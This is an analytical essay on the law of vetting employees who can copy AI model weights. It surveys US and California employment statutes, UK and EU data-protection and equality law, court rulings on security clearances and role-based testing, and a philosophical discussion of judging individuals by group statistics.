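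None of these schemes was designed to protect something that a thief can copy without removing it. Guards can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original file in place. Pathogens are a closer comparison, because a scientist can take a trace too small for any inventory to detect and grow more of it elsewhere. In both cases a yearly review may come months after the theft, and dismissing the thief does not undo it. The SL5 draft includes a physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that even a dishonest custodian could not send out the whole model quickly. This limit does not cover a training method that a researcher has memorised. To protect such methods, the draft relies mainly on the confidentiality agreement that employees at every level sign, and on the further restrictions that SenL-5 employees accept for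 the period after they leave. The value of both depends on whether a court would enforce them.

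## What employment and privacy law lets a company do

Federal law gives officials power over the people they vet for nuclear and pathogen work, but a private company that copies those programmes does not have that power. It must follow employment and privacy laws, which, as Just Security points out, focus on ordinary positions rather than jobs that affect national security.

Suppose Owen applies to an AI company in San Francisco for a job as an inference engineer, which would let him copy the weights of an unreleased model. The table shows which steps the company can take with everyone in that role and which must depend on facts about Owen.

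| Step | Allowed for everyone in the role | Depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Background report | Ordering one, with notice and written consent | A refusal, after he has had a copy |
| Credit report | Ordering one, if the role gives access to trade secrets | A refusal, after he has had a copy |
| Criminal record | Checking it after a conditional job offer | Any refusal because of a conviction |
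| Polygraph | Nothing | A request after a loss, on reasonable suspicion |
| Health | Questions after an offer, if everyone entering the job gets them | Withdrawing the offer |
| Monitoring | Logging work systems, with notice | Punishing someone for what the logs show |
| Citizenship | A restriction that a law or government contract requires | Judging anyone else's foreign ties |

### The background report

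If the company hires an outside firm to look into Owen's past, two statutes apply. One is the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers far more than credit. GovInfo's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the company to tell Owen about the report in a document that contains nothing else and to get his written agreement.

The other is California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must also name the firm and describe the nature and scope of its investigation. If Owen ticks a box to ask for a copy, the company must send it within three business days of receiving the report. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), he has this right even if he gets the job, unlike people in most other states.

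California allows employers to use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. The company can therefore check Owen's report for debts because of the job he wants, even if it has no reason to suspect him. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that the company must tell him which exception it is using.

The company has fewer duties if its own staff do the research. The FCRA doesn't apply to in-house checks, and ICRAA mostly doesn't either, according to Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). The main exception is public records such as convictions, lawsuits and tax liens, which the company must share with Owen, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*. Neither statute would require the company to give him a report if its investigators phoned his former colleagues or asked about business partners abroad. He might still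 obtain some of their notes under California's general privacy law, which lets applicants ask larger companies for their personal information.

The law is less clear about repeated checks, such as the regular rescreening that the Security Level 5 Task Force proposes. According to a 2019 California bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, it is ambiguous whether one ICRAA authorisation lasts throughout a person's employment. Legal Aid at Work advises workers that an employer needs new written consent for each later check unless it suspects misconduct, so a cautious company would ask every time.

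### A criminal record

Under California's Fair Chance Act, a company can't ask about an applicant's convictions until it has made a conditional offer. Suppose a background check then shows that the applicant was convicted six years ago of breaking into a former employer's network. Although that conviction is highly relevant to the job, the company can't automatically refuse everyone who has one. It has to assess whether this applicant's conviction has a direct and adverse relationship with the duties of the post, considering how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves.

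If the company still wants to refuse him, it must send him a preliminary notice with a copy of the report and give him at least five business days to reply. He gets five more if he disputes the record and is gathering evidence. He might show that he was 19 and had used a password nobody had cancelled. The company can consider this and refuse him anyway, but it must notify him again and tell him he can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

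The three factors come from *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*. In 1970 the railroad refused to hire Buck Green, a Black man, as a clerk because he had gone to prison for refusing military service. It rejected anyone convicted of an offence more serious than a minor traffic violation, and this policy excluded Black applicants at about two and a half times the rate of white ones. Green sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

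The railroad said it was worried about theft and dishonesty, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1975 that these concerns could not justify excluding people from every job for almost any offence, however old. Two years later, the court let the railroad consider convictions as long as it took account of the three factors. The court had rejected the policy because it covered too many offences and too many jobs, which leaves room for a narrower rule.

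Congress wrote the underlying test into Title VII in 1991. As *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) explains, the applicant must first show that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, which is called a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the particular job and meets a genuine business need. Even if it does, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without that impact.

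A rule for a whole role can pass this test. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* gives the example of a school bus operator that excludes drivers with recent drunk-driving convictions. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), another appeals court ruled for a Philadelphia transit agency whose rules barred a man from driving disabled passengers because of a killing 40 years earlier. The agency presented expert evidence that people with violent convictions posed a greater risk, and the man presented none in reply. An AI company with a similar rule for weight custodians would need its own evidence. In California, the Fair Chance Act would also require it to assess each applicant individually, whatever Title VII allows.

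### What Washington has stopped enforcing

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has largely abandoned disparate-impact cases. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that, after an executive order in April 2025, the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the Justice Department challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing reading of the law on 9 June 2026.

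In 2012 the EEOC also issued guidance that recommended using the three *Green* factors and individually assessing anyone excluded by a criminal-record screen. The commissioners voted 2–1 on 28 October 2026 to withdraw it, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions. Someone whom a security rule unfairly excludes will probably have to pay for a lawyer, since the EEOC is unlikely to investigate. A company that dropped individual assessments because of the October vote would avoid little trouble under federal law and would break California law.

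### Lie detectors and health questions

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers, including AI companies, from asking a job applicant to take a polygraph test or punishing a refusal. The Act exempts government employers and lets federal agencies test some contractors' staff who work with secret information. It also lets a few businesses, such as armoured-car firms and drug manufacturers, test certain applicants, but it has no exemption for trade secrets or AI.

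A private employer has more freedom to use a polygraph after a theft. It can ask an employee to take the test while investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was taken and the employer reasonably suspects him. It must explain its grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand and can't fire him based on the result alone. In California, the employer also can't require the test and must tell him so in writing. xAI might have been allowed to ask Xuechen Li, the researcher accused of copying its files, to take a polygraph. But it already had the logs, which were much better evidence.

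Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the company can't ask Owen about disabilities or require a medical examination before offering him the job. Some psychological tests count as medical examinations. The task force's "Private SF-86" would therefore have to leave out the government form's mental health questions, at least until after an offer.

After making a job offer, the company can ask health questions if it asks everyone entering the same job, and it must keep the answers confidential. It can refuse someone because of an answer only if the reason is related to the job. If the company says that a condition makes Owen dangerous, it must assess him individually and show a significant risk to health or safety that no reasonable adjustment would remove. This standard is harder to apply to a fear that he might sell the weights than to a fear that he might help someone make a biological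 weapon, but a psychiatric diagnosis would be very weak evidence that he would do either.

After an employee starts work, the company needs a job-related reason for any medical question. It would struggle to justify requiring most AI staff to have annual medical assessments like those at nuclear weapons sites.

The federal bar on clearing people who use illegal drugs is also hard for a private company to adopt. The ADA doesn't count a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, but since 2024 California has generally protected employees who use cannabis away from work. Jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance are exempt, but a company that copied the federal marijuana rule in its own vetting would probably break state law.

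### Watching people at work

An employer may generally log what staff do on its own systems if it tells them. These logs capture much of the evidence that mattered in recent cases, such as unusual downloads. Recording conversations is harder, because California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. The state also bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts.

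From January 2027, California employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law, AB 1883, also covers neural data, which measures nervous system activity. A manager can still notice that Nadia, the researcher with the debt, seems distressed after her divorce, but the company can't run software over her video calls to detect her distress. The law has an exception for tools that ensure safety, but employers do not yet know how far it extends. An AI company might argue that preventing the theft of a dangerous model counts as safety, but building a monitoring programme on that argument would be risky.

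### Acting on a warning from software

Starting in July 2027, another California law, SB 947, will limit what an employer can do with an automated warning. Suppose the company hires Owen, and a year later its insider-risk software gives him a high score because he has been copying large files at night.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the company can't rely solely on the score to discipline or fire Owen. If it relies primarily on the score, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as his work product or interviews with witnesses. The company must drop the score from its decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it. If the company goes ahead, it must tell Owen in writing that it relied primarily on the software, and he can ask for a description of the data about him that it used.

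This is also good security practice, because nearly all the people such software flags are likely to be honest. The reviewer may find that Owen copied the files because his manager had asked him to move a training run.

The law probably does not stop the company from acting quickly to protect the weights. It excludes "identity and access management tools", so it appears not to cover an automatic system that locks Owen's account after a large transfer. A long loss of access might still look like discipline, especially if it left him with no work to do. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it.

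SB 947 does not cover hiring. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader version that did. SB 947 also exempts software that a company needs in order to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract on developing national-security products. The voluntary partnerships in the president's June memorandum would not qualify for this exemption unless they led to such a contract. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. The law does not expressly let Owen sue the company himself, though he can complain to the commissioner.

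Before the company refuses Owen a job or dismisses him because of an outside firm's report, the FCRA also requires it to give him a copy of the report and a description of his rights. Afterwards, it must give him the firm's contact details and tell him that he can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. These duties are lighter when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate suspected misconduct, but some still apply, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023).

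### Foreign relatives and foreign passports

A question about foreign contacts will flag far more immigrants than other applicants, even if everyone has to answer it. Title VII covers national origin, so the company would have to show that the question is related to the job. It should be able to do so for an engineer who can copy the model weights, since foreign intelligence services do put pressure on people through their families. This would be much harder for a receptionist with no access to research, which is a legal reason to grade posts before asking personal questions.

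An applicant the company rejected because of her relatives could also argue that a less discriminatory alternative, such as a two-person rule for copying weights, would have worked as well. If the company already had such a rule, it would need to explain what risk remained. It could reasonably answer that two people can collude, or that a researcher can disclose a training method from memory.

Title VII has a national-security exception. An employer may refuse someone who fails a security requirement for the post, but only if the requirement is part of a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. The exception covers a clearance for a classified contract, but not a company's own Sensitivity Levels.

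The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII bans discrimination by citizenship only when it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Congress partly filled this gap in 1986 with an immigration provision, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which forbids employers with at least four employees to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents when hiring or firing. Employers may still restrict a job to citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

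Some companies have wrongly assumed that export rules require them to restrict jobs by citizenship. Honda Aircraft agreed in 2019 to pay $44,626 after the Justice Department found at least 25 job advertisements that unlawfully specified applicants' citizenship status. The company had misunderstood the export rules, which allowed it to hire permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum without a licence. The department repeated this in a 2023 fact sheet and advised employers to keep export checks separate from the paperwork that proves a person may work in the United States.

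In February 2025, the department dropped a case against SpaceX, which it had accused of refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum because of the same rules. The department may now be less interested in such cases, but its decision did not change the statute, and rejected applicants can still file their own complaints.

The three engineers who grew up in the same Chinese city have different legal protections. Jun, a permanent resident, is outside the export rules, and 1324b generally bars the company from rejecting him for not being a citizen. Mei and Wen, who are on work visas, don't have that protection. The company can decline to hire Mei for work that needs an export licence, but it can't reject her because of her ancestry or birthplace. Rejecting her for being a foreigner also carries some legal risk, because some courts have let non-citizens sue private employers under an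 1866 civil rights law. The company can ask all three about their contacts in China if it also asks Americans in the same role.

### Should the applicant see the report?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, told senators in April 2026 that ICRAA in effect stops companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He objects in his *Written Testimony* (Lyons, 2026) that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". This worry is reasonable, because a report might identify a colleague who spoke in confidence or show a foreign intelligence service which of its front companies investigators had discovered.

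Lyons wants Congress to give companies, particularly technology companies, federal authority to check employees for foreign influence and to override ICRAA where it interferes. When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption. Just Security supports a narrower version, in which Congress would define certain sensitive AI roles and remove only the state procedural requirements that obstruct vetting for them. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive checks itself and send the company a recommendation.

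ICRAA is less of an obstacle than the testimony suggests. Companies can do much of the work in-house, and the statute lifts its notice, consent and copying requirements when an employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. An investigator could therefore follow up a suspicious download without telling the employee. That exception doesn't help with routine screening, which covers facts that aren't wrongdoing, such as having a brother in Beijing.

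Overriding ICRAA alone would also not achieve what Lyons wants. The FCRA, a federal statute, would still require the company to show Owen an outside firm's report before refusing him because of it. Its national-security exception covers only government agencies investigating access to classified information, and even they must give the person a copy afterwards, with classified parts removed. Congress would also need to amend or override the FCRA, which Lyons's testimony does not mention, to let a private firm keep its report secret.

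The main argument for disclosure is that reports contain mistakes, and their subjects are often best able to notice them. Check My Ads (2026) describes how a subsidiary of the credit bureau TransUnion wrongly reported that a prospective tenant had convictions for child sex offences. The landlord rejected him. He could explain the mistake only because he learned what the report contained, and the landlord then relented but made him pay six months' rent in advance.

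A foreign-influence check could easily go wrong in the same way. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator might attribute another woman's job at a military university to Mei. She could prove the mistake with a diploma or an old payslip, but only if she saw the report. Otherwise, the company would lose a good engineer without becoming any safer, and the investigator's firm might repeat the error to her next employer.

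Lyons himself says that laws against Chinese espionage should target the party-state and not Chinese people, who he says are often its first victims. But Chinese applicants would probably make up many of those who failed a secret check, and they would have no chance to answer it. Another of his proposals, a public registry, would need less secrecy. Organisations would have to disclose any material support from a country of concern, including key employees' participation in foreign talent-recruitment programmes. A company could then ask Mei about an entry, and she could explain or dispute it.

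For the remaining cases, Congress could copy the FCRA's treatment of classified information. An applicant would receive the facts about herself, but not the names of informants or the investigators' methods. Ideally, she would get them before the refusal, when a correction could still affect the decision. Some facts would reveal their source, such as a remark that only one friend had heard. A company would have to withhold those facts from her or make its decision without them.

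### An office in London

If the same company opens an office in London, British law gives it less access to criminal records. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a time, and applicants for most jobs don't have to disclose them. An employer can ask for a basic check, which shows only unspent convictions. Fuller checks are limited to listed occupations, such as work with children, and the list doesn't include guarding model weights. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company also needs a specific legal ground for handling criminal-record data and must collect no more than its purpose requires.

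The GDPR lets Owen's British colleagues ask for the personal data their employer holds about them, including its notes on in-house checks. A private company can invoke the UK's national-security exemption, but not the FCRA's. It would have to show that withholding the particular information was necessary to safeguard national security, and protecting its commercial secrets would not be enough.

Monitoring must be proportionate. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer read his private messages at work. The court asked whether he had received advance notice, how intrusive the monitoring was and whether a milder method would have worked. By these criteria, logging access to model weights is easier to justify than reading everyone's messages.

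EU law applies to an office in Dublin or Paris but generally not to one in London. The GDPR lets companies use criminal-record data only where EU or national law authorises it, so the rules on criminal-record checks vary between countries. The GDPR also limits decisions made entirely by software, and the AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work.

UK law differs most from American law on nationality. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a London employer generally can't refuse Mei because she is a Chinese citizen, even if she is on a work visa. A neutral rule that puts Chinese staff at a disadvantage, such as a question about relatives abroad, is lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The act's national-security exception, unlike Title VII's, doesn't depend on an official security programme, but the employer's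 actions must be proportionate.

Complying with an American export order could therefore expose the London office to discrimination claims. The June letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals outside the United States, which in London would include nearly all the British staff. If the company let only its American employees there keep using the model, it would be treating the others worse because of their nationality, and an American regulation is not a defence under the Equality Act. The company could argue that it acted to safeguard national security, but it would have to convince a tribunal that cutting off every British engineer was proportionate. Switching the model off for the whole office might be legally safer.

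## What courts allow the state to presume

The US Constitution restricts governments but generally not private employers. If an AI company refuses Nadia access to its model weights on its own judgement, her protection comes from employment and privacy statutes. If a federal agency orders the refusal, carries out the vetting or advises the company to keep her out, she may also have constitutional claims. This distinction could soon matter because the president's June 2026 memorandum offers AI companies government help with vetting.

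The closest precedents come from shipyards, aircraft makers and military bases. Several of them involve people who worked for private companies.

### Barring people for what they belong to

A 1950 law made it a crime for Communist Party members to work in any plant the Defense Secretary had designated a "defense facility", once the party was under a final order to register with the government. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned Eugene Robel, a party member and machinist at a private shipyard in Seattle. He kept both his job and his membership after the Secretary designated the yard in 1962, and prosecutors charged him with an offence that carried up to five years in prison. By the time the Court ruled, he had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership.

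Six of the eight justices who took part ruled for Robel. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the law violated the First Amendment because it "quite literally establishes guilt by association alone". The law applied to passive as well as active members, to members who rejected the party's unlawful aims, and to people in non-sensitive jobs. Warren added that Congress could still pass a narrower law to keep would-be saboteurs out of sensitive posts.

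Justice William Brennan voted with the majority, mainly because Congress had given the Secretary no real standard for choosing facilities. He also objected that Robel had no chance to rebut the presumption that he was a security risk. The Defense Department had individually screened about three million contractor employees by 1956, which suggested to Brennan that it could have handled the problem more selectively.

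Justice Byron White, dissenting with Justice John Harlan, replied that some party members were probably harmless but that officials could hardly tell which ones before the sabotage happened, and that the law covered only about 1% of industrial establishments. The difficulty of telling members apart is a serious argument for any fixed rule, since individual checks miss most insiders who have no record of trouble. But it did not answer the majority's objection that the law penalised a constitutional freedom. Brennan accepted that party members might be more likely than others to commit espionage, and still voted to strike the law down.

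A modern equivalent would be a federal rule barring members of a group that campaigns to pause AI development from handling model weights. The members could rely on Robel's case even if the government showed that they were somewhat more likely to leak. The case would be much less help to an engineer excluded over a foreign debt, because the First Amendment does not protect debts.

### Losing a job on secret evidence

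William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was the general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. In April 1953 the Navy Secretary, without a hearing, asked the company to keep him away from all classified Navy work. The Supreme Court noted in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) that the company "had no choice but to comply with the request", because it had agreed to exclude anyone the military named. The company dismissed Greene, who had earned $18,000 a year and could find nothing better than a drafting job at less than $5,000.

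A board heard Greene's case a year later. It relied on informants whom he could not question and whom the board members had apparently never met. Most of the accusations concerned his former wife's politics and friends. Another was that he had attended a dinner given by an alleged Communist front in 1947. The Court observed that several of its own members had attended the same dinner.

The Court said that when the government seriously harms someone because of disputed facts, it must normally show him the evidence so that he can challenge it. But it held only that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away people's jobs in this way, and did not decide whether the Constitution gave Greene a right to see and challenge the evidence. Justice Tom Clark, the only dissenter, thought nobody had a constitutional right of access to military secrets.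 In 1960 President Eisenhower issued an executive order that gave contractors' employees a hearing and a chance to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential sources.

The outcome was worse for Rachel Brawner, a short-order cook for a private company that ran a cafeteria at the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cafeteria & Restaurant Workers Union v. McElroy* (1961), the factory developed secret weapons, and the company's contract barred it from employing anyone there who failed the factory's security requirements. The Navy decided that Brawner had failed them and withdrew her badge without telling her why.

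Five of the nine justices ruled against her. They found that the factory's commander had the authority he used, unlike the Defense Department in Greene's case. According to LexPlug's *Cafeteria & Restaurant Workers Union, Local 473 v. McElroy*, they also thought that the government's interest in managing its own base outweighed her interest in working at that particular place when she could still cook elsewhere.

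The majority assumed that the Navy could not have excluded her for being a Democrat or a Methodist. Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that this protection was worth little if the Navy could simply say "security" and refuse to explain. Brennan seems right, since a person who does not know the reason for a decision can hardly show that the reason was unlawful.

### What a court will review

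Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Trident submarine facility when the Navy refused him a security clearance. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* attributes the refusal to criminal convictions he had failed to disclose and his admitted problems with alcohol. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews dismissals of federal employees.

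In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to refuse a clearance. Deciding whether to clear someone means predicting what he may do, and the majority thought that the agency responsible for the secrets should make that prediction. The Board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had refused one. White, dissenting again, argued that Congress had given dismissed employees a right to a hearing, with no exception for clearances.

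Officials often cite the ruling as proof of broad or even unchecked presidential power over national security, although the case was originally about what Congress meant in a statute (Fisher, 2009, *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*). If the ruling rests on a statute, Congress could write a new one that let an independent body review the government's judgements about AI staff.

The law is less clear when someone claims that the refusal itself was unconstitutional, for example because the agency objected to their religion. In another 1988 case, *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, but that case concerned a dismissal, not a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls the question "a recurring source of confusion" and describes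 a petition from a man who had sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and wanted the Court to settle it. The Court did not take the case.

In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the Federal Circuit later extended the limits on review to people who never see classified information. Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician at the Defense Department, and Devon Northover worked for its grocery stores for military families. The department had graded both posts noncritical-sensitive. When it found the two ineligible for such posts, it suspended Conyers indefinitely and demoted Northover. Seven of the ten judges held that the Board could not review the merits of these findings either.

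The majority thought that even a grocery worker might notice an unusual build-up of supplies and tip off an enemy. FindLaw reports that Judge Timothy Dyk and two colleagues warned in dissent that if such a job was sensitive, it was hard to see which government jobs were not. Senator Grassley's office (2013) wrote to President Obama that the decision could weaken protection for whistleblowers, since an agency could present retaliation as a security judgement. The Supreme Court declined to hear Northover's appeal in March 2014. By then, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Northover v. Archuleta*, the department had reversed its decision on Conyers and rehired her.

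The grade of a position matters more in this ruling than in the others, because it determines whether an outsider may check the agency's opinion of the person. An agency that grades too many posts as sensitive therefore weakens its employees' rights. But the department made separate findings about Conyers and Northover rather than presuming that everyone in a sensitive post was untrustworthy, and the court refused to let the Board second-guess those findings.

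### Tests and questions that come with a job

In the 1980s the Customs Service began requiring a urine test from any employee who wanted a post that involved intercepting drugs, carrying a gun or handling classified material, even if it had no reason to suspect the employee of anything. The Supreme Court approved the tests for the drug and firearms posts by five votes to four in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that people who intercept drugs need "unimpeachable integrity and judgment", Education Week (1989) reported. He also worried that criminals could bribe or blackmail an officer who used drugs off duty.

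The majority sent the question of drug tests for posts with classified material back to a lower court. The Customs Service's list of such posts included messengers and baggage clerks, and the majority doubted that all these people handled sensitive information. An agency that wants to test people because of their role therefore has to assess accurately how sensitive the role is. Some summaries, including the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, incorrectly suggest that the majority approved these tests.

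Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because the government could not name a single case in which an officer's drug use had led to bribery or any of the other harms it feared. Of the 3,600 employees tested, five had tested positive. The same objection applies to AI companies, where there are few known insiders and nobody knows how many of them a given check would have caught. The majority answered that the government need not wait for a disaster when the possible harm is serious and the test is a limited intrusion. A test for employees who can copy the weights of a dangerous model would fit this reasoning better than a test for everyone at the company.

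The other ruling on role-based checks involved 28 people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs under contract. They had worked there for years without a government background check when new rules required one for contractors with long-term access to federal sites. Proskauer's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) explains that anyone who refused would lose access and face dismissal. The questionnaire asked about recent drug use and treatment, and investigators sent the employees' references open-ended questions about the employees' honesty.

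In *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part upheld NASA's background checks. Most assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects the privacy of personal information, while Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that it does not. Faegre Drinker (2011) summarises the majority's conclusion as allowing the government to ask reasonable questions if there are safeguards against public disclosure of the answers. The Court did not rule on what NASA could conclude from those answers.

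### Inquiry and conclusion

A government can more easily justify questioning or testing someone because of her role than treating her role or group as proof that she is untrustworthy. The customs officers could pass the test and take the promotion, and the NASA staff could answer the questions and keep their jobs, but Robel could not show that he was safe except by leaving the party.

None of these rulings states this distinction as a general rule, and it has exceptions. Brawner lost her access without a chance to answer, and Robel won because the law burdened his freedom of association. In the early 1970s the Supreme Court struck down several conclusive presumptions as unfair in themselves, but in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975) it refused to extend that approach. Courts would probably uphold a federal law that barred everyone with a fraud conviction from handling model weights.

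A check applied because of someone's role can also turn into a conclusion about the person. Requiring everyone who can read the weights to list their relatives abroad would be an inquiry, much like NASA's. But if the government then automatically rejected anyone who listed a relative in China, Nadia could answer every question truthfully and still have no way to pass. She would have a stronger argument against the automatic rejection than against the questions, though she might still lose.

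### "Do not grant access"

Suppose Nadia's company accepts the government's offer of help. It sends an agency the names of everyone who will be able to read the weights of its next model. A month later the agency returns the list with "do not grant access" next to Nadia's name and no explanation. The company follows the advice and dismisses her because it has no other work for her.

The company formally made the decision, so Nadia could bring a constitutional claim only if a court held the government responsible for it. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is responsible for a private decision if it forced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. A court would ask whether the company could safely have ignored the recommendation and whether it had ever ignored one.

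Companies can decline the government's help, which suggests that they can also ignore its advice. But under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies do not mention vetting recommendations, yet a company with large defence contracts might follow the recommendations in case officials interpret the policies to cover them. The June letter that made Anthropic switch off two models might also make such a company more cautious.

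Two of the older cases would help Nadia here. The Navy's letter about Greene was also called a request, but the Supreme Court looked at its real effect. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the Court applied the Constitution to drug tests that federal rules allowed private railways to run but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and asked to share the results. If Nadia's company instead weighed each recommendation against its own evidence and sometimes granted access anyway, a court would probably treat the refusal as the company's own.

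The table assumes that she can show the government was responsible, except in the last row.

| What Nadia could argue | What helps her | What stands in her way |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody authorised the agency to act on secret evidence | The memorandum mentions only "assisting with personnel vetting" | The president or Congress could authorise it explicitly |
| She had no chance to answer | Greene's lost career | Brawner's lost badge |
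| The agency misjudged her | Any mistake she can identify | Courts' reluctance to review security predictions |
| The agency objected to her ancestry, religion or lawful politics | Robel's case, and the ban on discrimination by the government | She does not know the reason |
| The company broke employment law | Statutes that apply whoever gave the advice | The company can say it relied on the government |

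Nadia's best argument may be the one about authority. In Greene's case, in 1959, the Supreme Court found that neither of two executive orders on protecting classified information allowed officials to end someone's career without letting him challenge the evidence. The phrase "assisting with personnel vetting" is at least as vague as those orders. The memorandum gives Nadia no new rights, but it leaves her constitutional rights in place. Winning on this ground might not help her for long, because the president could sign a more explicit order. A court would then have to answer the constitutional question that the Supreme Court avoided in Greene's case.

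Her claim to a hearing depends partly on where else she can work. If only one company receives the recommendation, the government can compare her to Brawner, who could still find work as a cook. But only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the agency gave all of them the same recommendation, her case would be closer to that of Greene, who could no longer work in his field.

Courts have also not settled whether they would defer to the agency as they did to the Navy in Egan's case. That ruling was about who may see the government's own secrets, while the weights of a commercial model belong to the company and are usually not classified. The government could reply that the grocery worker did not handle classified information either, but unlike Nadia, he worked for the government. Deferring to the agency here would let it decide who may hold a private job that involves no government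 secrets, which goes further than any of these rulings.

Nadia could try to find out what the agency knows. The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents request their own records from federal agencies, with exemptions for classified material and some investigative files. Nadia, a citizen, and Jun, a permanent resident, could apply, but Mei and Wen, who are on work visas, could not.

### A carpenter in Sweden

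European human-rights law, by contrast, treats secret vetting as an interference with private life that the state has to justify. Torsten Leander began work as a carpenter at a naval museum in Karlskrona in August 1979. According to Statewatch's *Sweden*, the museum sent him home two weeks later, and its director then told him he had failed the security check. He never saw the police information behind the decision.

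Sweden graded posts by security class, and the class determined how much of a person's police file the employer could see. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the judges of the European Court of Human Rights agreed that storing and releasing this information, while refusing Leander a chance to refute it, interfered with his private life, but they found the interference justified. The Court accepted that the system worked partly because people did not know what was in their files, and it relied on safeguards such as supervision by officials independent of the government. The judges split four to three on whether Leander had had an effective way to complain.

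The file turned out to contain nothing that made Leander a security risk, and in 1997 the Swedish government apologised and paid him compensation. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), the European Court ruled for other Swedes who could not challenge the information the security police held about them. The Council of Europe reports in its account of the case that Sweden set up an agency in 2008 that people can ask to check whether the state has secretly monitored them.

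If a British agency sent the same unexplained recommendation to an AI company's London office, the engineer named in it could therefore demand a clear legal basis and independent supervision, but she would not necessarily be entitled to see the evidence.

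## Whether it is fair to judge people by their role

A lawful rule can still be unfair. Suppose an AI company denies Mei, a Chinese engineer on a work visa, access to its model weights because it believes Chinese citizens are more likely to steal them. Even if the company is right about the likelihood, Mei can object that she has stolen nothing and that the evidence is about other people. An engineer who must accept close monitoring because of his job could make a similar complaint.

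### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) tried to explain why people resist this kind of reasoning. She imagines a taxi that forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. Mrs Smith can't see its colour, but Red Cab owns 60% of the cabs in town, so there is a 60% chance that it is responsible. A civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%, yet most people would be uncomfortable making Red Cab pay. The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of her cases, two men separately shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man is 95% likely to have fired it, but it seems wrong to convict him of murder on that basis. The philosopher Lewis Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed that people outside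 philosophy share such judgements.

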